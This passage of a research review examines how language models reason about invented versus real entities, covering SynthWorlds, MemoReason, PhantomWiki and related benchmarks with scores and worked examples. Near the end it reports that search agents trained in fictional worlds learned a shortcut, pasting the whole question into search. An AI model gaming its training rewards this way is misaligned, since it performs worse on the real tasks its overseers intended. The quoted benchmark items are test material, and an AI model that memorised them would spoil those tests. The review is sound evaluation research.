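A model that answers yes to both may have applied the same everyday rule both times and given too little weight to the strange sentence about barbers. Outside a test, it would often be sensible to doubt such a sentence. The error shows that the text didn't override what the model had learned about surgeons, but the model may still be able to reason from a stated rule.

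Replacing familiar words with nonsense can help to show whether a model fails because an exception conflicts with its prior knowledge or because it has trouble following exceptions. Suppose a model is told that Edda is a surgeon in a country where surgeons only give advice, but still says that she stitches wounds. A second version of the test makes Edda a "korvel" in a country where korvels only give advice and "plomics" do all the "glisting". If the model correctly says that Edda doesn't glist, conflict with its prior knowledge likely caused the first error. If it gets both versions wrong, it probably has trouble following the exception.

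Saparov and He made a similar comparison in PrOntoQA, using three kinds of rules. Some were true, such as that cats are carnivores, some used nonsense words, and others arranged real words at random, which usually produced falsehoods such as "All mammals are cats". The model did much better with true rules than with nonsense rules, and only slightly better with nonsense rules than with false ones. So most of the drop from true to false rules came from losing the help of stored knowledge, and little came from contradicting it. However, random arrangement doesn't guarantee that every rule in a question is false, which may have weakened the effect of contradiction.

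Questions with rules that contradict real-world knowledge can be easier for a model than questions with nonsense words. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B scored 52.5% with false rules and 35.9% with nonsense words, where an answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right. Familiar words may be easier for a small model to keep track of, even when the statements are false.

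Models can also follow the prompt over what they have learned. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to seven billion parameters on text about made-up things that fell into categories based on shared properties. The models tended to extend a new property to other things in the same category. When a prompt implied different categories, they followed the prompt. But they had only recently learned the original categories, so these were probably easier to override than what a model has learned from a large amount of text about surgeons.

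Sadhu and colleagues found that models resisted new facts about invented things even though they had no stored facts about them. A model that ignores the sentence about Velmar's barbers could therefore be relying on knowledge from training or on a conclusion it drew earlier in the conversation. Giving all the facts before asking anything would rule out the second explanation.

Yin and colleagues designed ALCUNA's organisms to be consistent with existing knowledge, whereas earlier tests gave models false facts about real things. But KnowGen chooses each changed value separately, without checking, for example, that an animal's new diet suits its teeth, so some of its organisms may contradict expectations by accident.

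Facts that fit expectations have the opposite weakness, because a model can guess the answer without reading them. For example, it could guess that a surgeon stitches wounds. The safest facts for a commonsense test, such as dates, neither fit nor contradict expectations.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester invents Maret Tolvacek, checks that the name is new, and writes three facts:

1. Maret Tolvacek was mayor of Orvenby from 1962 to 1970.
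2. She died in May 1974.
3. Orvenby named its new library after her in 1981.

The question is "What is the latest year in which a reporter could have interviewed Maret Tolvacek face to face?"

The unstated rule is that both people have to be alive for a face-to-face interview. To reach the answer, 1974, the model has to use the date of death, ignore the other dates, and infer that a reporter could still have met her in the first months of that year.

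Her name may suggest a part of the world, but it gives no clue to the year. Two obvious shortcuts, choosing the last year in the text and choosing the year her time in office ended, lead to different wrong answers. A lucky guess is also unlikely because the answer is a year.

| Answer | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | The model applied the rule but excluded the year she died | Move her death to December |
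| 1970 | It used the end of her term, perhaps because it took the question to be about interviewing her as mayor | Ask when she died, then say that the interview need not be during her term |
| 1981 | It chose the latest date, or didn't apply the rule | State the rule and ask again |
| A year that isn't in the text | It misread a date, guessed, or confused her with someone else | Ask the question without the three facts |
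| "The text doesn't say" | It didn't supply the rule, or thought it had to use only the text | Say that it may use everyday knowledge |

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) is a precedent for sorting errors this way. Its categories for wrong answers about hierarchies of kinds include reversing a relation and making up entities.

A single answer is weak evidence for any of these explanations, and even 1974 could be a guess. The tester would need to ask about many invented people, varying the dates and the order of the facts. If a model often gives the end of the term but can always report when the person died, it is interpreting the facts correctly but choosing the wrong one. If stating the rule fixes most of the errors, the model can apply the rule but doesn't reliably do so without being told it, which is what a commonsense question is meant to test.

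The same example can also test whether a model follows a stated exception to everyday expectations. The tester could add that people in Orvenby can talk face to face with the dead for three years after a death, which changes the answer to 1977. A model that answered 1974 to both versions would have applied the everyday rule in each and ignored the exception in the second.

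## Comparing familiar and invented entities when the facts are supplied

Tests like PhantomWiki include only invented people, so they can't show how much of their difficulty comes from unfamiliar names. Two groups have therefore asked models the same questions about familiar and invented entities, supplying the facts in both cases, and got different results. In *SynthWorlds* (October 2025), Gu and colleagues found that models given the right documents did at least as well on invented entities as on real ones. In *MemoReason* (2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues found that models still did somewhat worse on the invented ones.

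### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the knowledge advantage gap, or KA:

KA = *P*(real) − *P*(invented)

*P*(real) is a model's score on questions about real entities, and *P*(invented) is its score on the same questions with invented names. The gap between the two scores is measured first when the model has only its memory and again when it can use external knowledge. The first gap minus the second is the number of points by which external knowledge narrows the gap. A negative result means that the gap widens.

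Without documents, a model can answer questions about invented people only by luck, so *P*(invented) should be close to zero, and the gap between real and invented people is roughly the score the model can reach from memory. If the documents contain every fact the question needs, a remaining gap suggests that the model uses those facts less well for invented people. If some facts are missing, the model can fill them in from memory for real people but not for invented ones, which also produces a gap.

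### How SynthWorlds builds two matching worlds

Gu and colleagues' program works as follows:

1. It starts with entities from Wikipedia's lists of popular pages, repeatedly adds entities that Wikidata connects to them, and keeps a core in which everything has at least 19 connections.
2. A language model renames the entities, in the same consistent way as Toronto and its university. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent.
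3. The program moves every date forward by 39 years, which preserves their order and the intervals between them. It leaves out other numbers, such as heights, because a mountain 8,848 metres tall is recognisable as Everest under any name.
4. GPT-5-mini writes an article about each invented entity from the renamed facts, and then swaps in the real names. Writing the invented version first keeps the model from adding real facts it has memorised.
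5. The researchers tell GPT-5-mini that each invented article describes a renamed real entity and ask it to guess which one. They remove every article it guesses correctly.

In the invented world, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn in 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood in 1974. The sentences about the two men are otherwise the same. The familiar and invented worlds each have more than 6,000 articles and 161,000 facts. Two of the researchers checked 798 facts in 28 articles and found no contradictions. The whole project cost $372 in model fees.

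The substitutions have some flaws. Moving the dates puts Quor's last award in 2043, although the article describes it in the past tense. One question set in the real world is about when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", apparently an invented name that the program failed to change back.

The researchers then wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that combine two to four facts from different articles. One question asks what year the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* was nominated for a particular Hugo Award. The model must find the screenwriter, Harlan Ellison, in one article and the year, 1971, in another.

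They scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the expected answer, and recall is the share of words in the expected answer that the model gave. A perfect match scores 100.

### Scores with and without the documents

Gu and colleagues tested four models in four settings. In the first, the model had no documents. In the second, a search program fetched documents once. In the third, the model alternated between reasoning and searching for up to ten steps. In the fourth, the researchers gave it ten articles, which included all the necessary ones and some irrelevant ones. Each cell in the table gives the F1 scores for real and then invented entities, with the gap in brackets.

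| Model | No documents | One search | Alternating search and reasoning | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 (21.4) | 49.8 / 24.4 (25.4) | 54.3 / 38.1 (16.2) | 88.1 / 90.1 (−2.0) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 (18.8) | 37.3 / 17.2 (20.1) | 46.8 / 38.3 (8.5) | 75.4 / 80.3 (−4.9) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 / 1.6 (15.5) | 41.0 / 20.2 (20.8) | 30.7 / 18.4 (12.3) | 66.4 / 76.7 (−10.3) |
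| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 / 1.8 (19.8) | 43.5 / 22.1 (21.5) | 38.3 / 23.6 (14.7) | 73.6 / 82.8 (−9.2) |

The models scored almost zero in the first column, which confirms that the new names hide the answers. A single search raised every score but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. Alternating search and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively, compared with having no documents. This method also narrowed the gap for OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, but mainly because they did worse on real entities than with a single search. Gu and colleagues say these models had trouble following the method's required format.

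When given the right documents, all four models did better on the invented entities than on the real ones. The difference is small enough to be chance for GPT-5-mini but not for the others. Gu and colleagues think memorised facts about real entities distract models from the text.

The reversal could also come from the questions and the scoring. One question treats Princess Margaret of Connaught as the godparent of the German emperor William I, who was born 85 years before her. It evidently swaps the two people in Wikidata's fact, since he was her godparent. A model that knows the history may reject the expected answer, but it has no memorised facts that contradict the version with invented entities. A model that correctly answers "Kaiser Wilhelm" instead of "William I, German Emperor" also gets no credit for word overlap. An invented emperor has only the name given in the text, so a model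 is more likely to answer in the expected form.

Even if these problems account for the whole reversal, the four models had no visible difficulty using documents about unfamiliar entities, though they did have difficulty finding them.

### Why searching works less well for invented names

With GPT-5-mini, a single search found 56% of the necessary articles about real entities and 45% of those about invented ones. Alternating search and reasoning raised these figures to 59% and 52%. With Gemini, the alternating method found 61% and 58%, the smallest gap of any model using that method.

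The search program uses language models to index the articles and match them to questions. These models have probably learned associations between certain real people, universities and countries, which can help them find a relevant article even when it shares few words with the question. They have no such associations for Caleb Ardent. Gu and colleagues suggest that search programs built on language models may generalise poorly to new material.

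The formula used earlier for SeedRG gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a single search helped GPT-5-mini equally in both worlds on questions it couldn't answer from memory, its score on real entities would be about 41, which is 16 points higher than on invented ones. The actual gap was 25 points, so about 9 must come from something else, such as better search results for real names. With alternating search and reasoning, the same calculation predicts a gap of 13 points, close to the actual 16.

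Some of those 9 points may come from models combining memorised facts with incomplete search results. If the search returns Ellison's nominations but not the article that names the screenwriter, a model that has memorised who wrote the episode can still answer, which it can't do for an invented episode.

A partial fact might also help a model recall the rest. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had failed three times and gave the model a related fact that did not contain the answer. For a question about when Tom Gores's team won the championship, the fact was that he owns the Detroit Pistons. With such facts, five models answered 25% to 39% of the questions they had failed from one dataset, but only 3% to 6% of those from another. On the first dataset, telling the model what type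 of thing the question was about worked almost as well. Much of the improvement may therefore come from trying again with a different prompt.

### Finding a way between pages

The second task in SynthWorlds has 1,000 pairs of start and target pages. A model has to get from the start page to the target by clicking links, within 30 steps. Half of the shortest routes take five clicks or fewer. The model sees either only the links on each page or both the links and the full text. The table gives the percentage of targets reached in the real world and the invented one, with the gap in brackets.

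| Model | Links only | Links and text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 / 19.8 (31.0) | 52.3 / 30.6 (21.7) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 / 15.6 (20.5) | 41.5 / 28.0 (13.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 / 13.2 (15.4) | 31.5 / 22.4 (9.1) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 / 16.2 (23.7) | 45.6 / 30.3 (15.3) |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 45.3 / 17.4 (27.9) | 49.4 / 31.6 (17.8) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.6 / 16.2 (27.4) | 45.4 / 28.5 (16.9) |

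Adding the text raised success by 9 to 14 points in the invented world but by less than 6 in the real one, where models already knew much of what was in the text. For example, one model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. With only the links, 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini's mentioned at least one entity that, like Belgium here, had not appeared on any page the model had visited. With the text, these figures fell to 35% and 15%.

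The remaining gap between familiar and invented entities is weak evidence that the model reasons poorly about invented ones. The model sees only the pages it has opened and the target page, so it lacks facts about the pages in between. A person who knows Belgium would also find Brussels faster than an imaginary city, because they would already know some of those facts.

### How MemoReason rewrites real articles

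Tighidet and colleagues put all the necessary text in the prompt, so the model does not need to search for it. They used 100 documents on well-known topics such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. Most are introductions to Wikipedia articles, but the documents for one of the nine themes, attacks on the public, are news reports. Each document has 12 questions, one for every combination of four question types and three answer types.

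The question types are extraction, where the document states the answer; arithmetic; reasoning about time; and inference, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The answer types are:

- **Variant:** the answer changes when the names and numbers change.
- **Invariant:** the answer stays the same.
- **Refusal:** the document doesn't contain the answer, and the model should reply that it can't be determined.

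The researchers then made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing its names, dates and numbers, following rules that keep each version coherent. For example, if a report mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in order, and the new values come from a limited range around the old ones to prevent impossible results, such as a person living to 800. The researchers also softened descriptions that would identify the original, such as "the greatest sprinter".

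Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, rules and invented names. Fifteen people then spent about 200 hours checking the material and changed almost half of the questions and answers. The researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the invented entities did not exist.

Tighidet and colleagues keep the questions paired because of a problem they see in CofCA, a 2024 benchmark by Jian Wu and others. They say models also did worse on CofCA's fictional material than on factual material, but the two sets had different passages and questions, so the difference could come entirely from one set being harder. The fictional entities also had no real counterparts, so nobody could check whether a model's wrong answer was one it had memorised about a counterpart.

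### Lower scores with the text in the prompt

All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions with variant answers. The last two columns of the table show the drop in percentage points for all of these questions and for the inference questions alone.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions, real → fictitious | Fall on variant reasoning questions | Fall on variant inference questions |
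|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% → 92.3% | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.7% → 90.3% | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% → 88.8% | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.8% → 87.7% | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.1% → 86.3% | 6.5 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% → 85.9% | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 76.9% | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% → 75.6% | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% → 66.4% | 7.8 | 15.7 |

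The abstract's figure of "up to 15.7%" is the fall in accuracy for one small model on one type of question. The gaps over all questions were smaller, between 1.3 and 5.3 points, because accuracy changed much less on invariant and refusal questions. Only three models did significantly worse on reasoning questions with invariant answers, and accuracy on refusal questions rose for some models and fell for others.

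A drop of a few points in accuracy can still be a large relative increase in errors for a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 3% of the variant reasoning questions wrong with real entities and about 11% wrong with fictitious ones.

Models also sometimes failed on the real version of a question but succeeded on a fictitious one. Claude got 5.5% of fictitious questions wrong when it had answered the matching real question correctly, and 2.1% of real questions wrong when it had answered a matching fictitious one correctly. The first rate was higher for all nine models, and clearly higher for seven, so random variation in the answers can't explain the overall pattern.

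Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether more familiar names led to larger accuracy gaps. They looked up how often the names in each document occurred in the training data of OLMo 3 7B Think and found no clear relationship between this frequency and the model's loss of accuracy. But they chose famous topics, so few of the documents may have been unfamiliar enough for an effect to appear.

### Whether models repeated the real answer

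One explanation for the lower scores is that models repeat a memorised answer instead of reasoning. One document closely resembles Wikipedia's introduction to France, but with invented names and dates. A question asks how many years passed between the country's liberation, in 1938, and the formation of its current system, in 1949. The correct answer is 11. A model repeating the answer for France would reply 14, since the real dates are 1944 and 1958. OLMo 3 7B Instruct replied 9, which matches neither answer.

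Such mistakes seem to be typical. Tighidet and colleagues report that the models' wrong answers to variant reasoning questions matched the real answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. They also tested four models with the real names kept and only the numbers and dates changed, in case the invented names had stopped models from recalling the real facts. The rates were still between 2.0% and 3.2%.

These rates understate the share of wrong answers that were copies. The researchers calculate a rate for each question and average these rates, counting a question with no wrong answers as zero. Claude's rate of 2.0% over 300 questions is equal to six questions on which every wrong answer was a copy. Each question has ten fictitious versions, so between about 6 and 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers were copies, or 2% to 18%. The upper limit is lower for the other eight models. Copying is therefore a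 minor cause of the errors, though its true share may be higher than the published rates. A stored fact could also mislead a model at an earlier step without appearing in its answer.

### Partial replacement and longer reasoning

Tighidet and colleagues tested seven models on documents in which they had replaced between 10% and 90% of the entities with new ones. Accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the entities were new, and for six of the models it then rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points when all of them were. Claude's accuracy, for example, was 95.7% with no replacements, 91.9% with 80% replaced and 92.3% with all replaced. If models simply found new names harder, accuracy should have fallen steadily as more entities were replaced.

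The researchers suggest that a mixture is harder because some statements about familiar entities contradict what the model has learned. This is plausible, but the rises are too small to be strong evidence for it, and most of the loss remains when there are no familiar entities to cause a contradiction.

More reasoning did not remove the gap either. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy from 90.8% to 94.3% on real documents and from 87.7% to 89.9% on fictitious ones. At high effort, both scores fell by about 1.6 points. The gap was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at medium and high, but chance could explain this change. OLMo 3 7B Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, beat OLMo 3 7B Instruct by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real documents and by 12.6 on those about fictitious ones. In both comparisons, reasoning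 improved accuracy on familiar entities at least as much as on unfamiliar ones.

### Why the two results differ

SynthWorlds and MemoReason both tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so the choice of models can't explain why their results disagree. With the right documents, these models scored 9 to 10 points higher on invented entities than on familiar ones in SynthWorlds, but about 3 points lower in MemoReason.

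The type of question explains at most part of the difference. SynthWorlds questions mostly require a model to look up one fact after another, whereas most of MemoReason's require calculation or inference, and scores usually fell most on inference. But all nine models also did worse on MemoReason's variant extraction questions, which only ask for something the document states, and the drop was significant for six of them.

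The difference in source texts could matter more. MemoReason's real documents are mostly existing Wikipedia text, which probably appeared many times in models' training data, whereas GPT-5-mini wrote new text for the real articles in SynthWorlds. MemoReason may therefore measure familiarity with a passage as well as with the entities in it. Rewording the real documents before the test would help to separate the two.

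MemoReason also changes more of the numbers than SynthWorlds does. SynthWorlds moves every date by 39 years, which keeps the intervals between dates the same, while MemoReason draws new values that can make a calculation easier or harder. Tighidet and colleagues tested the effects of names and numbers separately by changing one at a time for three models on the invariant questions. OLMo 3 7B Instruct did significantly worse with new names, and Qwen3.5-35B did significantly worse with new numbers. Neither change had a clear effect on OLMo 3 7B Think. Harder calculations are unlikely to have caused the large falls in performance on inference questions, which are not mainly about numbers.

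Some replacements may also make the text harder to understand. The fictitious version of France renames the Fifth Republic the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" and describes it as a semi-presidential system. A council is not a system of government, so a reader has to work out what the name refers to. This would be harder than the original for any model, even one that had never read about France.

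Differences in scoring and instructions may also help explain why the MemoReason and SynthWorlds results differ. MemoReason uses a language model to accept answers that mean the same as the expected one, so a model doesn't lose points for using another name for a real person, as it can in SynthWorlds. MemoReason also tells models to reply "Cannot be determined" when the document lacks the answer. If unfamiliar names make a model more cautious, it might give this reply to questions it could have answered. Counting how many of the wrong answers are "Cannot be determined" would test this idea.

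The results suggest that models use a complete set of supplied facts almost as well for invented entities as for familiar ones. Models probably do slightly worse with invented entities, since MemoReason used paired questions and its results were consistent across nine models. The cause could be the entities, the familiarity of the passages or the rewriting. The gaps of 8 to 25 points in SynthWorlds arose when models had to find the documents themselves.

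### Training search agents in fictional worlds

*PhantomEnvironments* provides some evidence that answering questions about invented people, as all these tests require, is relevant to real use. The researchers trained four small models to search a PhantomWiki world of 1,000 invented people, using about 55,000 questions with chains of up to seven relations. The training rewarded only the final answer. They then tested the models on questions from other benchmarks, most of them about real entities.

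The table gives F1 scores before and after training. The last column is the difference between the two SynthWorlds scores.

| Model | HotpotQA | SynthWorlds, real | SynthWorlds, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 60.9 | 17.7 → 34.6 | 9.9 → 34.2 | 7.8 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 → 64.1 | 23.6 → 39.1 | 15.6 → 40.6 | 8.0 → −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 30.8 | 3.8 → 27.0 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
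| Phi-4-mini | 36.1 → 47.6 | 17.3 → 26.7 | 10.3 → 18.3 | 7.0 → 8.4 |

Every model improved on real questions, although the training contained no facts about the real world. Part of the gain may come from simply learning to send a query and read the results. Llama's low starting scores suggest that it could hardly do this before training. But the models also had to learn to split a question into steps and search for each one, which is useful for real questions too.

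The gap closed for both Qwen models but not for Phi-4-mini, and Llama's small change could be due to chance. The abstract claim of better transfer is therefore separate from the claim that the gap closed, which holds for only two of the four models.

The researchers also trained the models on the same number of real questions, answerable from Wikipedia. Real training worked better on three older benchmarks based on the same edition of Wikipedia, where Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7, compared with 52.2 after fictional training. But on SynthWorlds, real training widened the gap between that model's scores on real and invented entities from 8 to 11 points. In one pair of training runs, the model scored 37.6 on real entities and 25.1 on invented ones after real training. After fictional training, it scored 35.9 on real entities and 34.8 on invented ones. Fictional training nearly closed the gap, mainly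 by raising the score on invented entities.

A likely reason is that memorised facts can earn rewards when the training questions are about real people, but never when the people are invented, so the model has to search. Models trained in fictional worlds can still learn other shortcuts. When the researchers added conditions such as "whose hobby is reading" to the questions, models learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare hobby was often enough to find the right article. This made them worse at real questions, which they needed to split into steps.

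If a test with invented entities predicts performance on real ones, models that do well on one should also do well on the other. Successful training alone doesn't prove this. In MemoReason, the nine models rank in the same order on real and fictitious documents, except that Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B Think swap places. The four models trained in fictional worlds also rank in the same order on SynthWorlds' invented questions as on four of the five benchmarks with real entities. Both groups are small and their models differ widely in ability, so the agreement is weaker evidence that such tests can separate models of similar strength.
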